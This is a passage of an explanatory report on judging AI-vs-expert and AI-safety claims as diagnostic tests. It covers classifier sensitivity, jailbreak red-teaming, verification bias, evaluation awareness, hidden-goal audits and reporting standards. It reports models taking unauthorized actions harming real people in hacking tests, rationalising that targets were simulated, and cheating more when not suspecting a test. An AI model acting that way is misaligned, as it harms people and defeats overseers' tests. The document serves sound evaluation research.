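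The combined measure works like a positive predictive value. It gives the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were worth making, but not their number. The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people could make any number. The best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human reviewer.

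Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five as a stricter bar for AI, but it could also have helped the systems by stopping them before they reached their weaker criticisms. A later test gives some evidence against this. When the researchers raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from 5 to 15, the share of good criticisms rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%, though AI did the grading in that test.

The scientists also compared whole reviews, and judged that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human in 48.6% of their assessments, so the best human was ahead in slightly more than half. A reporter could therefore write opposite headlines about the same study, depending on whether they used the results for the average criticism or for the whole review.

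The test conditions favoured each side in different ways. The researchers told the AI systems to support every point with quotations, which probably raised their scores for evidence. The scientists evidently knew which reviews came from AI, since they had to say which AI reviewers matched the best human, and this could have biased their ratings either way. Picking the best of up to three human reviewers after reading their work favours the humans, because luck partly determines which reviewer comes out best. Since journals eventually published all 82 papers, the study can't show how well AI recognizes papers that journals should reject.

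Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers, not replace them. Of the AI systems' criticisms, 26% were ones that no human had raised, and about 82% of those were correct. But pairs of criticisms from different AI systems matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different people, so three AI reviewers would offer much less variety than three people.

### Claims that AI falls short

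Studies that find AI worse than experts can have the same faults. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Testing an old model with its reasoning switched off doesn't show that AI in general can't do a task.

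The typical paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available on Epoch's index of AI capability. That is about a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the test dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model listed on the index, the typical gap was 3.52 points. They acknowledge that they don't know whether a newer model would have changed any particular paper's result.

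### Results that survive these criticisms

Some improvements are too large for a flaw in the human baseline to matter. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the special adapter. The way the designers chose the human players may be open to dispute, but it can't explain that rise.

A machine-checked proof of an open mathematical problem needs no human baseline. GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time OpenAI announced it. A program checks every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. The AI system also can't have memorized a solution that nobody had found. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem.

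Such a proof shows that an AI system, with whatever help people gave it, solved that problem, but not how often AI succeeds. A system that tried 500 open problems and solved three would have three valid proofs and a success rate below 1%. To show that AI is better than mathematicians at solving open problems, researchers would also have to report its failures and compare its success rate with that of mathematicians who had a similar chance to work on the same problems.

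## Do claims about AI safety have the same faults?

Solving three of 500 open mathematical problems is an achievement, but a filter that misses three of 500 requests for help with a chemical weapon may have failed, because those three could be the ones that lead to serious harm.

AI companies use filters, also called classifiers, to block dangerous conversations. A filter is a diagnostic test whose target condition is a harmful request. An evaluation for unsafe behaviour is also a diagnostic test. The AI model takes the place of the patient, and the target condition is a tendency to deceive people, sabotage work or break rules.

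### Rare requests and false alarms

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a filter has 95% sensitivity. The table shows what happens to a million requests at two false positive rates.

| Per million requests | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 500 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 16% |

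If the filter has a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real. A company that banned every user the filter flagged would nearly always ban the wrong person, but it could reasonably use the same alarms to send conversations to a slower, more accurate check.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports both detection and wrongful refusals for filters that Anthropic built to guard its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model against requests about chemical weapons. The researchers tested the filters on 5,681 jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) of kinds left out of the filters' training. The guarded model blocked over 95% of them, while the model alone blocked 14%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

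Anthropic's summary of the *Constitutional Classifiers* study describes this increase as not statistically significant, but if the estimate is right, there would be about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks in their own collection. Because the collection had thousands of attempts, this probably raised the measured sensitivity only slightly. The case mix matters more, since the filters wrongly blocked about 1.5% of easy chemistry questions and 26% of hard ones. An average over all traffic obscures this difference because few people ask about advanced chemistry.

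Sensitivity also depends on which cases are tested. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers a single technique, much as a cancer test might be very good at finding one type of tumour. A filter's sensitivity may also fall after its release, because people whose requests are blocked can try something else, whereas tumours don't change in response to a scanner.

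A newer system from Anthropic flagged 0.05% of real traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, although it is the share of all traffic flagged, including any harmful requests. Since harmful requests are rare, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, which would be a large improvement. But the flag rate doesn't show how many flagged requests were harmful or how many harmful requests got through.

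The same gap affects claims about loosening a filter. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on its Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Judging the change also requires an estimate of how many more harmful requests the looser filter misses.

### The conversations nobody reviewed

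A company that reviews only the conversations its filter flags can calculate the filter's positive predictive value but not its sensitivity. This is verification bias, because the filter's result determines which conversations the company checks. If the filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, the company doesn't check the other 99,000 for cases the filter missed.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
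|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

The filter caught 200 of the 1,190 harmful conversations, so its sensitivity was 17%. Reviewers who read only the flagged conversations will see none of the harmful ones it missed, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Only 1% of the unflagged conversations were harmful, but there were so many unflagged conversations that they included most of the harmful ones.

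Reviewers could discover this by reading 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, about 10 of which would be harmful. When harm is rarer, random review requires much more reading. In the first example, the filter missed five harmful requests in a million, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 unflagged requests to expect to find one. They can reduce the reading by sampling more heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this, provided that they also sample the lowest scores.

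Two studies of a simpler test show how much a review of only flagged cases can leave out. Both used programs that detect a model's refusals by looking for stock phrases. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), researchers read 67 flagged answers and confirmed 63 as refusals, a positive predictive value of 94%. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), researchers also checked unflagged answers. They found refusals in 46 of the 47 flagged answers and 34 of the 113 unflagged ones. The program's positive predictive value was 98%, but its sensitivity was only 57.5%.

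Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The search had left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and those contained a fourth incident.

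The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding all four is some evidence that the scan works, but a scan that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude would not have reviewed any incident that the first stage missed.

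Sometimes the reference standard is another filter. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed count as true negatives. Some of the false positives may also have been real misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

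Researchers also have to decide how to count cases where the test gives no result. In *BioFirewall* (2026), AI models screened biological sequences for hazards but sometimes refused to examine them. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Counting refusals as alarms instead of leaving them out changed the measured sensitivity about tenfold. Counting them as alarms credits the model for caution, but a refusal doesn't show that the model recognized the hazard.

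### AI reviewers and human reviewers

People can't read every conversation, so companies increasingly use AI models to review outputs. High overall agreement with human reviewers can hide serious failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example in which two AI judges review 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe, and each agrees with clinicians on 95. One judge misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but raises five false alarms.

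The result of a comparison can depend on whether researchers keep the borderline cases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared an AI classifier called WildGuard with three people who judged whether a model had refused each of 450 prompts. WildGuard matched the human label for 96.3% of the answers on which the people agreed, but it matched the majority label for only 89.5% of all the answers.

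WildGuard could not have outscored people, because people supplied the answers that counted as correct. The same was true of the AI judges that approved most of the unsafe advice on children's health. Researchers could set a standard independent of both AI and human reviewers by planting security flaws in some computer programs, then having both groups review the same programs without knowing which were flawed.

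### No failures in 300 trials

If a model behaves unsafely in 1% of trials, the chance that it will pass 300 independent trials in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A perfect record in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the model would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three:

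highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. If researchers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they have tested only ten cases. Ten cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The rule doesn't apply to a search for jailbreaks, because the attempts are not a random sample of what a determined attacker might try. Cunningham and colleagues report that paid testers sent 569,000 queries to an earlier version of their system and found some serious weaknesses, but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all the dangerous questions in the test. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. For the final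 version, Anthropic reports one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system is hard to jailbreak, but different testers might do better.

### When the model suspects a test

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in office work. But a test made up of ordinary office tasks might have missed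 the behaviour. Researchers can report results for the two kinds of task separately, as they can for early and advanced cancers.

A model's suspicions can change the case mix in a way that researchers can't easily control. AISI found that in 96% of the episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't mean that the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that possibility. But if a model did behave better under suspicion, the test could be badly misleading. For example, the model might misbehave in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't.

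| | Share of cases in which it suspects a test | Overall rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| During the evaluation | 96% | 1.4% |
| In ordinary use | 10% | 9.1% |

Researchers could report only the trials in which the model showed no suspicion, but only 12 of 300 trials would qualify. Zero failures in those 12 trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

A better approach is to give the model the same task with and without signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. It cheated in 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling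 from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Being told about a test is also different from suspecting one.

Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a meaningful choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

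Believing that a situation is simulated can make a model behave worse. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the challenge in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model could be excused for harming people whenever it wrongly concluded that they weren't real.

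XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. Better training should also help in ordinary use, while good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test may not last.

### No biopsy for intentions

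Some safety claims are about what a model intends, such as the claim that it isn't hiding a goal it would pursue if nobody were watching. Researchers have no equivalent of a biopsy to check such a claim. They can question the model, but its answers may be false. Examining its internal workings is another index test, whose accuracy also needs checking.

An AI judge can't supply the missing standard either. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of one of Anthropic's safety reports, the company used Claude Mythos Preview as one of two judges of Mythos Preview's own behaviour. The other judge, Claude Opus 4.6, produced similar trends, so there was no sign that Mythos Preview's judgements were biased in its own favour. But both judges came from the same company and could miss the same problems.

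Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal, then test whether investigators who don't know the goal can discover it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with four teams, and three found the goal. With enough such models, and others trained without a hidden goal, researchers could measure an investigation's sensitivity and specificity.

Testing a detection method on models with planted goals has the weaknesses of a case-control study. A goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, just as very sick patients are easier to diagnose. The models without a planted goal are also only presumed to have no hidden goal. A method that finds every planted goal may therefore still miss accidental ones, though a method that can't find planted goals is unlikely to be reliable on accidental ones.

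Researchers can also test for behaviour instead of intentions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. Checking a transcript for sabotage is easier than establishing a motive. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* still calls such evaluations "nascent", because they have to show what a model will do, not just what it can do.

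Without a reference standard, a developer's overall verdict relies heavily on judgement. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", but by the release of Mythos 5.1 it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Revising a rating in response to evidence is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would raise it again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests for biological risk. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the company's next danger threshold, but wants to know what test result would have.

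### Why publish imperfect tests?

Developers have a good case for using and reporting imperfect tests. They rely on more than one filter, and a second filter that catches half of what the first misses would raise sensitivity from 95% to 97.5%. The gain is smaller if both filters tend to miss the same things.

Sharma and colleagues add that a dangerous project requires many correct answers, so a filter can be useful without stopping every request. They assume that an attacker as good as their best tester would get a detailed answer 60% of the time, so the chance of getting ten in a row would be less than 1%. They present this as an illustration, and it assumes that the answers are independent and that the attacker can't try again or find the information elsewhere.

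Imperfect tests can also show progress when they are repeated. AISI's testers could bypass every system they examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak increased about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

Developers deserve credit for publishing bad results that outsiders might never have learned of otherwise. Anthropic disclosed the incident its first search had missed. It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report*. No test of the filters' accuracy could have revealed this, because a filter has a sensitivity of zero when it is switched off.

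Medical researchers can usually describe a test in full, but a full description of a safety filter could help people get past it. Sharma and colleagues left out some details for this reason. A developer can still publish how many unflagged conversations its reviewers read and how many of those were harmful, because neither number helps an attacker get past the filter.

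## Which reporting standards would make the claims trustworthy?

Medical journals deal with missing numbers through reporting guidelines, which list the facts that every paper of a certain kind should include. The 2015 version of STARD, the guideline for accuracy studies, covers patients, tests and results, but not how developers trained a program or which version of it the researchers tested. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, September 2025) extends STARD to cover both.

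### What STARD-AI asks

Sounderajah and colleagues involved more than 240 people in a process that included repeated rounds of voting, and ended up with 18 items that are new or differ from the 2015 list. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items, some of them in several parts. These matter most for comparisons with experts:

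| Subject | What researchers should report | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and data | Which patients and which data they excluded, and whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | 7, 10 |
| Source and labels | Where the data came from, who labelled it, and how experienced they were | 11, 12 |
| AI system | Software version, and how developers trained and tested the system | 13, 15a, 15b |
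| Threshold | The threshold, the reason for it, and whether they fixed it in advance | 15c |
| Reference standard | What it was, why they chose it, and whether the people applying it knew the AI system's results | 16a, 16b, 17b |
| Case mix | How severe the disease was, what the other patients had, and whether the base rate matches the intended use | 26a, 26b, 28 |
| Results | The two-by-two table, with confidence intervals | 30, 31 |
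| Errors and fairness | Any analysis of errors or of differences between groups of patients | 23, 35 |
| Openness | Registration, protocol, funding, commercial interests, data and code | 36–40 |

Under Item 7, papers should report exclusions at two levels, patients and scans. Suppose researchers enrol 500 patients with one scan each, exclude 20 patients for being too young, and then discard 90 scans for being blurred. A paper that counts only the excluded patients will report a loss of 4%, when the true loss is 22% and mostly made up of the hardest images.

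Item 15c distinguishes thresholds that researchers set in advance from those they explored afterwards. A team that tried every threshold on its test cases and kept the best one would have to report that. Item 26b covers which other conditions the people without the disease had. In a study of pancreatic cancer, this would show whether any controls had an inflamed pancreas.

Reporting results by patient group can change whether an AI system appears to outperform experts. Suppose an AI system detects 90% of skin cancers in 900 patients with light skin and 60% in 100 patients with dark skin, while a dermatologist detects 85% in both groups. The AI system's overall sensitivity is 87%, 2 points higher than the dermatologist's, but its sensitivity is 25 points lower in patients with dark skin. A study that never analyzed the two groups separately could follow STARD-AI without reporting this difference,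 because item 23 covers fairness assessments only "if undertaken".

The checklist has other gaps. Under item 1, the title or abstract should include at least one measure of accuracy, so sensitivity alone would be enough. No item mentions the experts compared with the AI system. An expert is also an index test, so item 15a, which requires enough detail to repeat the index test, should cover how many doctors took part and whether they could use a textbook. But researchers who think of the AI system as the only index test could complete every item without reporting those details. The checklist also doesn't require the number of cases that only the AI system got right and the number that only the expert got right, which are needed to judge whether one outperformed the other in a paired design.

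### Guidelines for other kinds of study

STARD-AI is one of many reporting guidelines for AI research in healthcare. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) found 27 published between 2020 and 2025. The main ones cover different kinds of study.

| Guideline | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CLAIM 2024 | Studies of AI in medical imaging. It has 44 items, which researchers answer with yes, no or not applicable |
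| TRIPOD+AI | Models that estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Healthcare studies of language models that work with text |
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use of an AI system with real patients |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trials of treatment or care that involves AI. It adds 14 items, including how people and the AI system worked together |
| PROBAST+AI | Risk of bias in prediction models, with separate ratings for how developers built a model and how researchers tested it |

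PROBAST+AI differs from the rest because reviewers use it to judge a study's quality, as they do with QUADAS-3. The developers of QUADAS-AI, a version of QUADAS for AI, announced it in 2021 and published a plan for it in 2024, but Kachmar and colleagues could find no finished tool by 30 September 2026. They found a 2026 dental review whose reviewers reported using QUADAS-AI and cited the 2021 announcement. Readers who see that name on a rating should check which questions the reviewers asked.

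The number of guidelines creates work for researchers, and no single one is enough. Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, examined 16 guidance documents for medical imaging. None fully covered a system's development, testing, clinical use and later monitoring. Their median score for clear presentation was 86%, but they scored only 35% for how rigorously they were developed. STARD-AI scored 99% for rigour in the review by Vinay and colleagues. These scores don't measure whether papers improve when researchers use a guideline.

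All these documents focus more on the study than on the headline claim. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, a 2024 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, addresses such claims directly. It argues that they often lack specificity, context and a firm basis in evidence, and supplements the existing guidelines with guidance for researchers, editors and peer reviewers.

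A report on Microsoft's 2025 study that followed this advice would replace "AI diagnoses better than doctors" with something like "On difficult written cases from a medical journal, MAI-DxO named the right disease about four times as often as generalists who had no references or colleagues to consult." The result is still impressive, and readers can immediately see which conditions another study would have to change.

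### Do checklists improve research?

The original STARD statement probably improved reporting, though not by much. In 2015 Korevaar and colleagues reported that accuracy studies published in leading journals in 2012 covered about 15 of its 25 items on average, compared with about 12 in 2000, before the statement existed. Some of that gain might have happened without the statement.

Reporting in AI studies is no better. According to *Artificial intelligence‐based motion tracking in cancer radiotherapy*, a 2024 review, few AI studies met the key items of CLAIM. Kachmar and colleagues cite an analysis of papers that mention CLAIM, in which researchers often said they had followed it but didn't supply a completed checklist. They conclude that saying this is not evidence that anyone filled in the checklist. They also object to reviewers using CLAIM to score quality, which its developers never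 intended.

Even a completed checklist can leave out a lot. One research team that used AI to analyse sound recordings filled in 39 of the 48 entries on its STARD-AI checklist. The nine blanks include the intended sample size, the analysis of errors and fairness, registration, the protocol, funding and commercial interests. Some of this information may appear elsewhere in the paper, and leaving an entry blank is more honest than filling it in falsely. But the missing entries would help readers judge whether the result came from chance or selective reporting. Most of the other entries give only a location, such as a paragraph of the methods, so readers still have to check whether that paragraph contains the required information.

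*AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* (2026) reports following the "core principles" of STARD-AI. The study compared 25 patients with the most common type of liver cancer and 25 with a rarer type, cancer of the bile ducts inside the liver. If a score correctly identified 90% of each group, its positive predictive value for the rarer cancer would be 90% in the study, but 61% if that cancer made up 15% of cases, which is closer to ordinary practice. Following the guideline didn't prevent this problem, but readers can correct for it because the researchers reported the size of each group.

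Reporting guidelines therefore make a study's faults visible but don't remove them. The CheXNet paper could have fully met a guideline by explaining that its four radiologists both supplied the labels and were compared with the model, but the comparison would still have had incorporation bias. Critics could identify the bias only because the paper described this procedure. A guideline protects readers only if someone evaluates the methods reported, so journals need reviewers who will reject a paper for a flawed method as well as for a missing description.

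People can also be slow to learn that a guideline has been published. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, still described STARD-AI as under development 13 months after STARD-AI was published.

### What AI developers report

AI companies announce most of their results in model reports, also called system cards, which no journal reviews. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is the closest equivalent to STARD for these reports. It has 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The criteria cover the danger a test relates to, how the evaluators built and graded the test, how they ran the model, the results, the human baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results.

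Under one STREAM criterion, developers should state what score would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before running the test. In STREAM's example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. A score above 60% would lead to more tests. Reporting these thresholds would answer the complaint that outsiders can't tell what result would make a company raise its risk rating.

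Like STARD, STREAM covers only reporting, so a full score doesn't mean that the tests were sound.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline but don't show whether the standard has changed anything. Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, but they sent their ratings to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

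Of the 23 criteria assessed, 16 were each at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the evaluators had prompted the model, or a description of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Coverage varied even within a report. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

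The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had to select every correct statement, while Gemini only had to pick one answer from a list. A human baseline is hard to add afterwards because the available scores may come from a different test.

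The same change of format hid progress between OpenAI's o1 and its successor, o3. On the version with one correct answer, both models scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving virology problems. On the version that required identifying every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report stated which format it had used but didn't explain that the choice could matter. The recommended version came out after the report, so OpenAI could not have used it.

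A test is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests in which an AI system carries out a task by itself. One of the tests they examined, τ-bench, counted empty answers as successes on some tasks. Reporting such a score with the exact model version, a confidence interval and a human baseline would not make the test valid, because the score would still include those false successes.

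### What the law requires

Three American states now require the largest AI developers to publish some of this information. Their laws apply in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

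| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published from 2028 |
| Report on each new model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | The same |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 15 days | Reported within 72 hours | Reported within 72 hours |
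| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires developers to say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same ban, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

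These duties are much looser than STREAM. The laws require "summaries" without saying how detailed they must be. They don't mention the number of trials, false alarms, the human baseline or how many unflagged conversations the company's reviewers read. They don't cover a claim that AI outperforms doctors unless it bears on catastrophic risk. They also don't cover claims about models trained with less computing power, however capable. New York may become stricter, because its regulator can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

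Illinois goes furthest by requiring an independent audit every year. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety must check whether a large developer has complied with the state's AI safety law. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave auditors access to unredacted documents, barred financial ties between auditor and developer, and banned payment that depended on the findings.

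But the audits will mainly check companies against their own standards, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. If a developer promises in its framework to run 300 trials of a new model, and runs them all without a failure, an auditor can confirm that it kept its promise, but the model could still fail once in every 100 uses. Such an audit is valuable because it would catch a developer that skipped its tests, but somebody else has to judge whether the tests were good enough. New York's legislators considered a similar audit but dropped it during negotiations.

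### Ten lines for any claim

Journ
als' guidelines apply to papers, and the state laws apply to a handful of companies. Neither would have required Mayo Clinic to report REDMOD's specificity in its press release. A shorter list of reporting items could accompany a claim wherever it appears, including in an announcement or on a company's website.

The table proposes one, with entries for an invented study. Its press release might read "AI finds 90% of broken wrists, outperforming doctors".

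| What to report | Fault it exposes | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The exact claim, naming the system, the experts and the task | A headline broader than the evidence | The AI system finds more wrist fractures on X-rays than emergency doctors do |
| 2. How researchers chose cases, which ones they left out, and the base rate | An unrepresentative case mix | All 823 adults X-rayed for a wrist injury at two hospitals in four months. 23 missed their follow-up. Of the other 800, 240 (30%) had a fracture |
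| 3. What settled the right answers, and for which cases | Incorporation and verification bias | All 800 had a second X-ray and an examination two weeks later. Two hand surgeons judged these without knowing any earlier reading |
| 4. The system's version, settings and threshold, and when researchers fixed them | Choices tuned to the test cases | Version 2.1, with a threshold fixed before the first patient |
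| 5. The experts' number, specialty, tools and time | A weak human baseline | 12 emergency doctors each read all 800 X-rays, with their usual references and no time limit |
| 6. Checks for leakage | A high score without doing the task | Neither hospital supplied training data. With the wrist blacked out, the system did no better than chance |
| 7. Both kinds of error, for the system and for each expert | A missing specificity, or a misleading average | AI system: 216 fractures found, 56 false alarms. Doctors' average: 197 and 42. Two doctors found 216 or more with fewer than 56 false alarms |
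| 8. A confidence interval for the difference | Chance | Sensitivity 8 points higher (2 to 14 higher). Specificity 2.5 points lower (6 lower to 1 higher) |
| 9. The registered plan, and every comparison made | Selective reporting | Registered in advance. Version 2.0 also took the test and found 209 fractures |
| 10. What happened to patients or users as a result | Accuracy mistaken for benefit | Not tested |

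The press release is partly right. The AI system found 19 more fractures than the average doctor in the study, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also raised 14 more false alarms, a trade-off many hospitals would accept. But two of the 12 doctors did at least as well as the AI, and all 12 were emergency doctors, not specialists who read X-rays all day. Nobody knows whether any patient's wrist would have healed better with the AI's help.

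Readers can also use the reported numbers to estimate how the results would change under other conditions. If the AI system's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a family practice where 10% of injured wrists are broken, only half of the wrists it flagged would be broken, compared with 79% in the study. If all 23 missing patients had fractures that the doctors found and the AI system missed, the doctors would have detected 84% of fractures and the AI system 82%. That is very unlikely, but it shows that a small amount of missing data can threaten an 8-point lead.

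The list works the same way as the longer guidelines. If its third entry had been "the majority opinion of the 12 doctors", the study would have been much weaker, and a reader could have quickly seen why.

Most of these entries also apply, with small changes, to a claim that a system is safe. A company describing a filter against weapons requests would report how it collected the attacks and the ordinary conversations, and how its reviewers decided which were harmful, including in a random sample that the filter had not flagged. It would describe the attackers instead of experts, including their skills, time and pay. For the leakage entry, a company testing a model's behaviour would report how often the model identified a possible test and whether it then behaved differently. If the company observed no failures, it would use the eighth entry to report the highest plausible failure rate. In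 the last entry, it would report what happens after an alarm and how much harm has got past the system in real use.

### Cost, secrecy and new versions

Writing the ten lines takes an hour or two, but the work needed for good answers can take months. In the invented study, the 12 doctors made 9,600 readings. At a minute each, that is 160 hours, not counting the time needed to arrange 800 follow-up visits. A small research group could save time by having three doctors read each X-ray instead of all 12, which would take 40 hours and give a less precise result. It could also skip the follow-up and write "one radiologist's report" in the third entry. A limited study is acceptable if its claim is modest, and the list makes it harder to attach an ambitious claim to one.

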